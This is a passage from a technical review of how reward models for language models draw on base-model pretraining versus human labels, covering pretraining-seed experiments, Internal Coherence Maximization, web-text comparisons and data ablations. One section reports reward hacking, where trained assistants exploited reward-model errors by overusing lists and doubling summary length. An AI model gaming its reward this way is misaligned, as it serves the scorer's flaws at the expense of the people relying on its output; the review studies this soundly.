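Two public reward models by Yang and colleagues, one Llama-based and one Gemma-based, still show a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs, so the quantity of data is not the only factor. Both were trained with the penalty that preserves the ability to generate text, and Christian and colleagues suggest that this penalty may also preserve the base model's biases. That is plausible because generating text much as before requires activations that yield similar word probabilities, and those probabilities already contain the split. However, the two models also differ from the controlled runs in their data and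 training recipe, so isolating the penalty's effect would require the same runs with and without it.

None of these experiments compares the effect of the base model with that of the labels, which requires varying both. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, made this comparison for language models that generate answers. They trained two instruction-tuned base models (Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1) on each of two feedback datasets with each of two training methods, for a total of eight configurations. Each model then chose what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. Murthy and colleagues used these choices to estimate how much weight the model gave to being informative, being kind, and appearing informative or kind.

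The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training, and the base model appeared to matter more than the dataset or the method. The comparison probably understates the effect of the dataset, because PPO, one of the methods, trains on scores from a reward model, and Murthy and colleagues used the same ready-made one for both datasets. In those runs, the datasets could differ only in their prompts and in the example answers used before PPO.

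### Why a gap might persist

A gap can persist through training even when the labels and the base model don't conflict. Raters of ordinary preference data seldom have to choose between love and freedom. If few pairs bear on a distinction, changing how the model scores it barely changes the loss, so training leaves those scores close to where they began. A persistent gap therefore does not by itself show that the base model overrode the labels. Testing whether a base model overrides conflicting labels would require labels that consistently reward the words it ranks low.

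The training method may also have limited how much the labels could change the models. Christian and colleagues trained rank-32 LoRA adapters, each of which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a 3,000 by 3,000 weight matrix, such an adapter has 192,000 adjustable numbers instead of nine million, and the change it makes can use only 32 independent directions. Training all the weights might have closed more of the gap.

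The validation experiment is some evidence against this explanation. The adapters that taught Gemma to answer with "duty" and "obedience" had rank 8, and they worked on prompts held out of training. So even a smaller adapter can change which value words a model favors when the examples target them. But that experiment made 50 passes over its 360 examples, at a learning rate 20 times that of the reward-model runs. The low learning rate and only two passes in the reward-model runs may have kept the models near their starting points as much as the rank did. Repeating a few of those runs with all weights trainable would test whether the rank mattered, and would take fairly little compute at this model size.

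### Varying only the pretraining seed

Replacing Llama with Gemma changes the pretraining text, the architecture, the tokenizer and the earlier post-training at once. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also affects the measurement, because a comparison of single-token rankings can use only the roughly 85,500 tokens that the two vocabularies share. Using pretrained-only versions rules out the earlier post-training as a cause, but not the other three.

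Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, made a much narrower change to the base model, varying only the random seed used in pretraining. The seed determined the initial weights and which sample of a shared web corpus the model saw. They pretrained T5, an older Google language model, from scratch with five seeds at each of three sizes. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each copy, again varying only the seed, which gave 25 per task at each size. The base models had received only pretraining.

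All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out pairs. At the largest size, average accuracy was 71.4% for summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% for assistant answers, with standard deviations below one percentage point. The models agreed much less when each had to pick the best of 16 new outputs. The table gives the share of prompts on which two reward models picked the same output; chance agreement would be about 6%.

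| Task | Parameters | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Assistant answers | 220 million | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| Assistant answers | 770 million | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Assistant answers | 3 billion | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Changing the pretraining seed lowered agreement in every row, so differences in pretraining affect a reward model's choices even when the corpus, architecture and labels are the same. Two large samples of one corpus contain much the same facts. The networks therefore probably differ in how they represent those facts, so an effect of the base model is not necessarily an effect of knowledge.

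The column for the same pretraining seed gives the baseline that single-run comparisons lack. For assistant answers at 3 billion parameters, two reward models trained on the same labels picked different answers on 45% of prompts when they shared a base model, and on 56% when their base models had different pretraining seeds. An experimenter who trained one reward model per base model and saw them disagree on half the prompts would have no evidence that the base model mattered.

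Some of these disagreements must be near-ties, so Eisenstein and colleagues also compared scores. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored the winner 2.21 points above its average for a single summary. The improvement was 1.96 points when scored by reward models with the same pretraining seed, and 1.68 when scored by those with different pretraining seeds. Reward models trained from the same base model evidently share some of its errors and overrate the same summaries.

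### From value words to correct answers

The word rankings show that tendencies carry over from the base model, but not that knowledge does, because no fact makes "love" a better answer than "freedom". Testing whether knowledge carries over requires questions with right and wrong answers.

Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from their 40 chat models on one small preference dataset and compared each with the Llama 3 model in its size group. The best alternative scored up to 14% higher on RewardBench, a relative gain equivalent to going from 70 to 80 points. Reward models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families were consistently better than their Llama counterparts. The reward models' scores also correlated with the base models' scores on ordinary language-model tests, at 0.8 or more for many of the tests, as one would expect if the reward models drew on abilities that the base models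 already had.

They searched for the best learning rate separately for each base model, whereas Christian and colleagues used one for all. A shared learning rate may suit one base model better than another, in which case the difference in results reflects the learning rate. Separate tuning avoids this problem, but the training settings are no longer identical.

RewardBench also mixes correctness with chat quality and safety. *RewardBench 2* scores mathematics and factual accuracy separately, and trains each base model on two preference collections. The Tulu collection has 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o, and Skywork has about 80,000 from existing datasets. All three base models below are instruction-tuned. Random guessing scores 25%.

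| Base model | Maths, Tulu data | Maths, Skywork data | Factuality, Tulu data | Factuality, Skywork data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (instruction-tuned stage) | 62.3 | 60.7 | 74.3 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 66.7 | 75.4 | 62.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 64.5 | 71.6 | 69.1 | 60.6 |

On mathematics, changing the base model shifted the score by 10.9 points with the Skywork data but only 2.2 with the Tulu data. On factuality, changing the data shifted each reward model's score by 8.5 to 12.9 points, while changing the base model shifted it by at most 6.3. Whether the base model matters more than the labels therefore has no single answer that holds for both mathematics and factuality.

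With both collections combined, the Qwen-based model scored 71.6 on mathematics, compared with 69.9 for a reward model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. It led the model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama by 9.9 points. The gap was 7.1 points between reward models built on the pretrained-only versions of Qwen and Llama, so most of the lead may date from before instruction tuning. The evidence is modest because the mathematics test has 183 questions and each figure is the best of several runs.

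Both comparisons could also be unfair in ways that have little to do with knowledge. The factuality test used GPT-4o to decide which answers were accurate, with a second model as a check. Reward models trained on GPT-4o's preferences may have learned its judging tendencies along with some facts. In the mathematics test, three of the eight models that wrote the answers were Qwen models, two of them specialised in mathematics. *RewardBench 2* reports that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model or its relatives, whichever preference data they trained on. If the Qwen models wrote a large share of the correct answers, a Qwen-based reward model could gain points by favouring a familiar style. Rescoring the test without the Qwen answers would show how much of the lead remains.

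### Errors that all the base models share

Swapping the base model can only reveal the effects of differences between base models, so it misses whatever they have in common. If two base models learned the same misconception from similar web text, their reward models will agree on it, and the experimenter may attribute the agreement to the labels or mistake it for accuracy.

Eisenstein and colleagues give an idea of how common such errors are. They averaged the scores of five reward models in an ensemble, which should cancel errors that only one member makes. They used ensembles of their largest reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries, then had an even larger reward model compare the pick with an ordinary summary. The larger model scored the pick higher 90.0% of the time when the members had different pretraining seeds and 87.3% when they shared one, compared with 85.3% for picks by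 single reward models. Varying the pretraining therefore cancelled more errors, but many remained.

Eisenstein and colleagues then used the ensembles to train language models and looked for reward hacking, in which the language model earns high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model. The assistant began to use lists in about half of its answers, compared with about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, although raters had preferred only slightly longer ones. Training with single members of the ensemble produced similar distortions, so averaging the members' scores could not remove them.

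The labels are a likely source of the excess length, since raters already tended to choose longer answers and training amplified that preference. Lists are harder to explain, because the chosen answers contained no more of them than the rejected ones. The tendency toward lists may come from the shared corpus or architecture, or from some other feature of the labels that correlates with lists.

In 2025, Christian and colleagues found that most of their ten reward models scored common words higher, whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst. Controlling for each word's positivity weakened this pattern for the positive prompts but not for the negative one. They suspect the pattern comes from pretraining, since language models learn to give common words a higher probability. Swapping Llama for Gemma cannot test this, because both learned to predict text in which the same words are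 common. Training the same base model with different labels, or with no labels from human raters, could test it.

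## Reward models trained without human preference labels

An experimenter can test how much a reward model's judgments depend on human labels by training one without them. The base model receives unlabelled answers and a sentence stating the task, such as a claim that one response is more helpful than another, and an algorithm turns the model's predictions into training labels. If the resulting reward model performs about as well as one trained on human labels, pretrained knowledge and a task description were sufficient for that task.

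Without human labels, something else must determine which features of an answer the score depends on, such as the wording of the task or which passage a web author actually wrote next.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM takes a model that has only been pretrained and a set of unlabelled claims, and searches for the true-or-false labels that are most consistent with each other according to the model's predictions.

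The first part of the score is mutual predictability. For each labelled claim, ICM puts the other labelled claims into the prompt as examples and reads off the probability that the model gives to this claim's label. It then adds up the logarithms:

P(D) = Σ log p(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled claims)

Here *D* is the labelled set, x_i a claim and y_i its label. The sum is high when the labels seem to follow one concept that the model can pick up from the examples. Unfortunately it is also high when every label is "true", because a model that has just read a hundred trues will predict another. The second part, I(D), therefore counts logical contradictions. The rules are simple: "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true, and neither can two different answers to the same sum. The full score is

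U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

where α is a weight that Wen and colleagues set to 50 at first and sometimes lowered to 20 or 30 when the search was slow.

The paper's illustration has four claims: (1) lying is more harmless than honesty, (2) honesty is more harmless than lying, (3) hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and (4) writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. Only four of the 16 ways to label them true or false avoid contradiction. The table scores three of those four and the all-true labelling, using invented probabilities.

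| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | 0 | −21 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | 0 | −102 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | 0 | −241 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | 4 | −14 |

The third row mixes two concepts, so its labels predict each other poorly. The second row's labels are as consistent as the first's, but they reverse the concept. The word "harmless" in the claims distinguishes these two rows because the model already associates it with honesty, so the task description provides information that would otherwise have to come from a label.

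The all-true row has the highest score, even though the formula counts each of its two contradictory pairs twice. With α at 50, the penalty is too small to change that. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

The search begins with eight randomly labelled claims. At each step it draws a claim, usually a new one, and gives it the label to which the model assigns the higher probability given the current set. If the new label contradicts an old one, the search tries the consistent label combinations for the two claims and keeps the one with the highest score. It always accepts a change that raises U, and it accepts a change that lowers U by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the temperature T falls slowly, as in simulated annealing. At the first step T is 10, so the search accepts a drop of 5 points 61% of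 the time. By step 6,000 T is about 1, and it accepts the same drop less than 1% of the time. Accepting drops early on lets the search escape from a bad start, and starting with eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately.

### How close the self-generated labels come

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned each pretrained-only Llama 3.1 model on the labels it had generated (about 2,000 to 2,600 per task) and tested it on held-out items. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. In the GSM8K task, the model checks solutions to school mathematics problems, and in the Alpaca task, it judges which of two assistant responses is more helpful and harmless. "Golden" labels come from the benchmark's answer key.

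| Task | Model size | Self-generated labels | Comparison labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 70 billion | 90.9 | 92.0 (golden) | 81.9 |
| GSM8K verification | 8 billion | 77.0 | 78.1 (golden) | 75.1 |
| Alpaca preferences | 70 billion | 68.0 | 65.5 (human raters) | 65.2 |

Contrast-consistent search, an older label-free method that trains a probe, scored 63%, 67% and 53% on the same tasks. On a fourth task, guessing which of two blog posts was written by a man, ICM scored 79.7% and human annotators scored about 60%. The model is therefore unlikely to have learned this skill from such annotators' labels.

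Only the Alpaca task resembles reward modelling, and even there the model reads both responses and outputs true or false instead of scoring each one separately. ICM's 2.5-point lead over human labels is modest, since sampling error on 933 test pairs is about 1.5 points. The comparison also favours ICM a little, because each human training label came from one rater, while the test labels were majority votes of four.

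The TruthfulQA result is the least secure of the three. In early 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues pointed out in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that its consistency rule uses the answer key. Two answers to a question must get the same label if their true labels match, and opposite labels if they don't. Suppose four answers name four different cities as the largest in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and all four are wrong. The rule allows only "all true" or "all false", and the model can rule out "all true" because only one city can be the largest. The rule therefore leaks some information from the true labels into a method that was meant to use none. The rules for GSM8K and Alpaca don't have this problem.

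Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the official code and the original settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the generated labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 claims. Without existing labels to measure this accuracy against, researchers have no principled way to decide when to stop the search.

Their simpler methods, however, support the broader claim that a few thousand labels add little on these tasks. One method feeds the model's predictions back to it as examples for the next round and enforces consistency between rounds. Fine-tuning on the resulting labels closed 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on golden labels. On Alpaca, a prompt with a single randomly labeled example came within one point of prompts full of golden labels. Since the label carried no information, the example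 presumably showed the model what kind of question it was answering. A high Alpaca score is therefore good evidence of pretrained knowledge but rather poor evidence for ICM in particular.

Increasing the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples improved results with golden labels by roughly 10 points on GSM8K and Alpaca. The label-free methods gained less, mostly nothing, and some runs fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues infer that larger runs teach the model something new, though they did not run ICM itself at this size. Pretrained knowledge may match 2,000 labels but fall well short of 30,000, which matters because preference datasets are often that large or larger.

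### Equally accurate random errors, and poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues tested whether pretrained models tolerate wrong labels so well that any labels as accurate as ICM's would work equally well. They randomly corrupted golden labels to match the accuracy of the ICM labels exactly, then used each set as examples in a prompt. The ICM labels gave substantially better results on every benchmark, so neither tolerance of wrong labels nor label accuracy can fully explain their performance.

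Unlike random errors, which contradict whatever concept the other labels suggest, ICM errors are usually ones the base model would make itself. Wen and colleagues suspect that this agreement with the model's own understanding helps. If so, training on ICM labels also reinforces the base model's misconceptions.

The other control used an invented preference that no model could guess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and that poem always counted as the correct choice. The prompt was only to choose the better poem. ICM with the 70-billion-parameter Llama did no better than chance.

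This rules out that the algorithm finds just any regularity in the data. Choosing the sun poem every time would be consistent and probably easy to predict from a few examples, but nothing in the task description suggests it. The result also makes a hidden leak of the target labels in the general procedure less likely, although it isn't evidence about the special rule for TruthfulQA. Raters' preferences presumably lie somewhere between correct arithmetic and an arbitrary preference for the sun, and a house style or a company's refusal policy may be closer to the arbitrary end.

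### A reward model for a chat assistant

Wen and colleagues then trained a reward model on 5,000 pairs of responses labeled by the pretrained-only version of Claude 4 Sonnet. To label each pair, the model evaluated the claim "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". Because real assistant data are too long to fit many examples into one prompt, they used a variant of ICM that splits the pairs into groups, fine-tunes a copy of the model on all groups but one, and uses that copy to relabel the group left out. They trained a second reward model from the same base on production-quality human labels for the same pairs.

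The self-labelled reward model averaged about 79% on RewardBench, 6% better than a reward model trained on 512 human labels but worse than the one trained on 5,000. The difference was clearest on two hard subsets, difficult chat pairs and mathematics, where most of the reward models in the experiment were near chance and the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. For the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, self-generated labels were slightly better than 5,000 human labels.

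Next, they trained an assistant against each Sonnet reward model for 250,000 episodes. The two assistants did about equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels was better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

The judge in this comparison was the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, which was trained on preference labels. Human labels therefore determined what counted as a good result, even though the first assistant was trained without them. Equal averages mean that the two assistants scored equally well with this judge. The judge also came from the same developer as both reward models, so it may share tendencies with them that outside raters would not reward. The RewardBench scores avoid this problem, and they are less favourable to the label-free model.

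### Moral judgments

Moral questions are a harder test because they often have no answer that everyone accepts. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) ran ICM on four pretrained-only models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 2,024 everyday moral claims from the Commonsense Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. For every model, the generated labels agreed with crowdworkers at least 81% of the time.

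ICM improved accuracy unevenly on ETHICS, a benchmark organised by moral theory. On commonsense morality, it raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 65% to 86% and that of Mistral 7B from 67% to 96%. On utilitarian items, which ask which of two outcomes is more pleasant, their accuracy rose only from 52% to 60% and from 49% to 60%, respectively. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the difficulty of weighing consequences. The difference could also arise because web authors often condemn cruel acts explicitly but seldom compare how pleasant two experiences are.

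ETHICS used English-speaking crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and discarded ambiguous items. The test therefore keeps the judgments people agree on, which are the ones pretraining text is most likely to contain.

Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether models affirm human rights for 213 social identities, and ICM cut the rate of failure to affirm a right from 12% to 4.1%. This third result is weaker than it looks, because a model that labelled every statement "true" would never fail, and mutual predictability on its own pushes towards such uniform labelling.

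### Comparisons made from web text

Ordinary documents can supply the comparisons for training a reward model, without labels from a language model. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cuts mathematical web pages into passages of 1,536 tokens and splits each into a 512-token opening and a 1,024-token continuation. The true continuation is the chosen answer, and the continuations of the other passages in the same training batch are the rejected answers. The loss is Bradley-Terry plus a small penalty that keeps scores near zero. The 11 million tokens of training data make about 7,200 passages. In batches of 32, each opening is paired with 31 wrong continuations, which gives roughly 220,000 comparisons.

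Li and colleagues, whose frozen vision-language reward model used a similar loss, worked out what such training rewards in the ideal case. Applied to text, their argument gives

r(x, y) = log [ p(y | x) / p(y) ] + c(x)

where p(y | x) is how often continuation *y* follows opening *x*, p(y) is how often *y* turns up in general, and c(x) depends only on the opening. A language model learns to estimate such probabilities in pretraining, so the comparisons ask for little that it could not already compute. The formula has no term for truth. A correct answer scores higher only insofar as web authors tend to write it, and any continuation on the right topic will score fairly well.

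The choice of rejected answers therefore matters greatly. When Fan and colleagues allowed passages to break mid-sentence, a batch often contained neighbouring chunks of one page, so the reward model had to tell apart continuations on the same topic. Its average score on *RewardBench 2* rose 7.7 points above the untrained version's. When they cut only at sentence boundaries, which left mostly unrelated passages in a batch, the gain was 0.8 points. Li and colleagues saw a worse failure with images. A head trained to prefer human captions over a model's captions scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing gives 50%, since the two kinds of caption also differed in length and style.

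The 7.7-point gain came from the pretrained-only Llama 3.2 3B, which improved by 16.1 points on mathematics and 5.4 on safety. The safety gain suggests that the model drew on pretrained knowledge, since mathematical web pages could not have taught it much about refusing dangerous requests. But Fan and colleagues report the peak of each training run, and untrained models with different random heads already varied by several points on average, so part of the gain may be due to chance.

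The finished model scored 36.2, compared with about 25 for guessing. A reward model of the same size and family scored 74.7 after training on curated preference data. The version built on Qwen2.5 7B scored 57.0, but that base model was already instruction-tuned.

Fan and colleagues also used the Qwen-based reward model to train language models, and included a control that few such studies have: the same backbone with an untrained head. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 26.8% to 42.0% with the trained reward model and to 39.9% with the untrained one. About 13 of the 15 points therefore did not depend on what the reward model had learned from web text, though without the control they would have been credited to label-free training.

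A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer, and human labels for single steps are especially expensive. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained one without step labels or checks of the final answer. Like ICM, their method uses a language model's token probabilities to judge many solutions jointly, looking for the most plausible position of the first error in each. The resulting model located first errors up to 15 points more accurately than a language model used as a judge, and it chose among candidate solutions about as well as process reward models trained with labels.

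### When truth is not the most salient feature

Most of these benchmarks favor label-free methods because correctness is the most noticeable difference between the answers, the training set has similar numbers of true and false items, and every question has an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these conditions one at a time. They tested several kinds of probe and bootstrapped prompting on pretrained-only Llama models, but did not test ICM or any fine-tuning. Bootstrapped prompting, in which the model's predictions become examples for the next round, produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less computation.

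In one experiment, each GSM8K problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the answer in one of them, chosen at random, so the professor backed the wrong solution in half of the pairs. This lowered most methods' scores by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered most scores by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The size of the drop evidently depends on how much the feature stands out to the model.

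Stating the task more clearly did not reliably help. When the prompt asked which of a set of politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On another dataset, the methods, except for bootstrapped prompting, tended to label comments by toxicity even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness. ICM uses the wording of the task, rather than labels, to specify which feature to judge, and these results show that a method's output can follow a more salient feature despite the wording.

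Label-free methods also did poorly with unbalanced data. Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods could rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after training on examples that were 99% or 100% safe. No label-free method exceeded 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A probe trained with labels on a much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Imbalance is probably less serious for preference pairs because an experimenter can present every pair in both orders, which makes exactly half of the claims true.

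Questions with no correct answer seem more worrying for reward models. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value statements. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the politics. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics, which would be close to 100% for a good method and 50% for one that treated both kinds alike. Every label-free method stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematics solutions well. Preference data also contain many pairs with no correct answer. A reward model trained on its own labels would have nothing to correct the base model's existing leanings on these pairs, such as Llama's towards "freedom" or Gemma's towards "love".

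### Contamination

If the base model saw a benchmark's answers during pretraining, success on that benchmark would still count as pretrained knowledge, but the knowledge would be memorized answers that don't help with new questions. This is a greater concern for label-free reward models than for label-trained ones, because label-free methods are designed to bring out whatever the base model has stored.

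Wen and colleagues could not search Llama's training text, so they offer indirect evidence that the benchmarks had not leaked into it. Without examples, the pretrained Llama models scored only about 60% on TruthfulQA, 50% on Alpaca and 48% on GSM8K. The experiments also turned GSM8K and TruthfulQA into true-or-false tasks, which is not their published format. They also argue that training with random rewards improves Qwen models on such benchmarks, a sign of leaked data, but does not improve Llama models. The data for the Claude assistant were not in Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining corpus.

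The first argument is weak because ICM assumes that a model can hold information that a plain prompt does not bring out, which could include a memorised answer. Shrivastava and colleagues also found that a stray space at the end of the original prompts slightly lowered these starting scores. Changing the format doesn't help much either, since a model that remembers the answer to a problem can use it to check someone else's solution. The Claude data are the best evidence against memorisation, but 5,000 human labels beat self-generated ones there, so pretrained knowledge fell somewhat short in the cleanest test.

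### Sufficient knowledge that training may not use

If a label-free reward model matched a label-trained one and contamination played no part, the result would show that the base model's knowledge was enough to reach that accuracy, but not that the label-trained model relies on the same knowledge. The same limit applies to a successful linear head on a frozen backbone. Two reward models that are each right on 80% of pairs can disagree on up to 40% of them. The two Claude assistants had similar averages but different strengths, which suggests that their reward models rewarded slightly different things.

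When a label-trained reward model and a label-free one share a base model, comparing their judgments on each pair would be more informative than comparing their average accuracy, particularly on the pairs they get wrong. Any two accurate models will agree on many correct answers. If the label-trained model repeats unusual mistakes of the label-free model that the raters did not make, the base model is the likely source.

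## Withholding parts of the training data or the input

An experimenter can remove a chosen part of the data, rather than all the human labels, and compare the resulting reward model with one that had all the data. Researchers call this an ablation, and four kinds can help show where a reward model's verdict comes from.

| Withheld | What a change in verdicts measures | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
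| Some pairs, chosen at random | How many labels the reward model needs | Surface cues also need few labels |
| All pairs on one topic, or above one level of difficulty | Whether verdicts there depend on labels about it | The remaining pairs may share steps or cues with the missing ones |
| All pairs from one source, such as a dataset or a group of raters | Habits particular to that source | Sources also differ in topic |
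| Part of the input: the prompt, or some of the answer | Which text the score depends on | The reward model may never have seen such inputs |

Removing a topic or a source also shrinks the dataset, so the comparison model should be trained with the same number of pairs removed at random. The fourth ablation takes by far the least compute because it can use a reward model that has already been trained.

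### Fewer pairs

An experimenter can train reward models on random subsets of increasing size and plot accuracy against subset size to get a learning curve. The curve should rise steeply and then flatten if the labels only select among features that the base model already represents, because selection takes few labels. Accuracy would climb steadily if each label supplied one missing fact.

Suppose the base model represents 1,001 features, each of which favours one answer in every pair. One feature agrees with the raters 70% of the time, and the other thousand agree 50% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, about 580 pairs are enough to identify the 70% feature with 99% probability. With a million 50% features, about 920 pairs are enough. These numbers are the same whether the 70% feature is correctness or length, so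 a plateau in the learning curve doesn't show which of the two the reward model learned.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) measured learning curves for four public preference datasets of roughly 30,000 to 200,000 pairs. Their base models were three pretrained-only language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, plus the chat version of the largest, Llama 2 7B. More data brought only marginal gains on held-out pairs. Doubling the training set helped most on SafeRLHF, where it added 2.4–4.7%. The 7-billion-parameter models gained less from doubling than the smaller ones. This may be because larger base models already held more of what the labels reward, or because they were closer to the ceiling set by disagreement among raters.

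Adding training data often made no difference to RewardBench scores and sometimes lowered them. Reward models trained on SafeRLHF scored highest on safety pairs at every sample size, and those trained on UltraFeedback scored highest on chat. A reward model trained on 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF outperformed one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Shen and colleagues conclude that a small sample can be enough and that the data's composition may matter more than its size.

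This result may come from surface cues that make the safety pairs easy, rather than from elicitation. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on shortcuts in text classifiers, searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict the preferred answer. In the safety pairs, apologetic refusals predicted it with a precision of 100% and an odds ratio of 161. Didactic openings were predictive in mathematics, and markdown headers were predictive in factuality. The search didn't involve a reward model, so it doesn't show which of these cues reward models use. However, a few hundred labels would be plenty for a reward model to learn to favor apologies.

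Plotting a second curve for accuracy on conflict cases would help. If this accuracy rises along with ordinary accuracy, the labels are probably selecting correctness. If it falls below 50% while ordinary accuracy rises, they are selecting a cue.

A plateau in accuracy also doesn't mean that label fitting has stopped. The difference between Llama and Gemma kept shrinking in Christian and colleagues' runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, a range where Shen and colleagues would expect little gain on a benchmark. Not all accuracy curves flatten early, either. Llama 2's developers still saw improvement with 2.9 million comparisons.

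### Missing topics and difficulty levels

If an experimenter deletes every preference pair about planets, the base model still has what it learned about them from web text, and perhaps from instruction-tuning examples. The ablation is useful because a reward model that then judges planet questions correctly must have got any facts it used from the base model. Labels on other topics may still have taught it to reward correct facts, or just a confident tone. Failure is harder to interpret, because the base model may lack the facts, or the remaining labels may not have taught the reward model to use them. The second explanation probably applies to Razin and colleagues' experiment, in which training on mathematics gave chance accuracy on chat and code.

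In the difficulty version, only easy items have labels and the test uses hard ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tried this with chess puzzles in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI. The website Lichess gives each puzzle an Elo rating, as if it were a player competing against the people who try to solve it. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained-only models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining data included chess games, to predict the first move of the solution. They trained on up to 50,000 puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300, then tested on puzzles rated 2000 or more.

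The models often improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, up to a rating of 1500 or more. On the hardest puzzles, they did about as well as the same models without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. So fine-tuning on easy labels brought out no more knowledge of these puzzles than prompting alone did, and it may have pulled the models towards moves that work in easy positions. Burns and colleagues caution that the ratings measure how hard people find the whole sequence of moves, while the models only had to find the first move.

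Their second experiment used language tasks. They defined a question's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that answered it correctly, provided every larger model did too. For example, if the first, third and fourth of four increasingly large models answered correctly but the second did not, the question's difficulty was the size of the third. They kept the number of training examples, the test set and the accuracy of the labels (100%) constant, so only difficulty varied. Including harder examples generally raised accuracy, though large models trained on easy examples often performed well. For small models, accuracy fell again once the examples were too hard for them to fit.

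This definition of "easy" is poorly suited to separating knowledge from label fitting. The questions that even the smallest model gets right may be the ones where a surface cue points to the correct answer. If so, training on them would make correctness and the cue even harder to tell apart than training on a random sample would. Burns and colleagues also had GPT-4 rank the questions by difficulty. Training on the easiest 30% or 50% generalised very well, but they warn that this could be because noise in the rankings let some hard questions into the easy set.

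Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) later tested reward models directly in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They trained reward models from Llemma, a pretrained-only model for mathematics, on levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a set of competition problems graded from 1 to 5 in difficulty. They then sampled many solutions to each test problem and took a vote on the final answer. Weighting the votes by the reward model's scores beat an unweighted vote, and the advantage was larger at levels 4 and 5 than on easy problems.

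Their reinforcement learning results are weaker evidence. The 7-billion-parameter generator solved 12.2% of the hard problems before reinforcement learning and 14.1% after training on easy problems with rewards for correct final answers. The generator solved 14.9% when a reward model trained on easy problems also scored its attempts at hard ones. The test has about 260 hard problems, so the last gain is two problems.

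The programming results are clearer. A 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a reward model trained only on introductory problems picked one. The chosen programs solved 10.7% of 300 interview-level problems under the strict criterion, compared with 3.3% for a single program. Labels on introductory problems can hardly have taught the reward model what is special about interview problems, so it was probably relying on knowledge from the base model. But hard problems share many steps with easy ones, and some faulty programs look faulty at any level.

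*Generative Verifiers* (2024) compares models that output a score, as reward models do, with models that write out their reasoning before judging a solution. Both kinds were trained only on grade-school mathematics. On MATH, the reasoning verifiers used candidate solutions 6.4 times as efficiently. A reward model may therefore fail on hard problems because it has to produce a score at once, and that score may not reflect all the knowledge in the base model. The comparison is not quite even, because the reasoning verifiers also trained on explanations, which contain more information than labels. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote these explanations with access to reference solutions.

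### Missing sources and single pairs

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, removed the pairs of particular raters to find out what reward models learn from the way a dataset was put together. For each preference pair, they measured

memorisation = P(correct | pair in training) − P(correct | pair left out)

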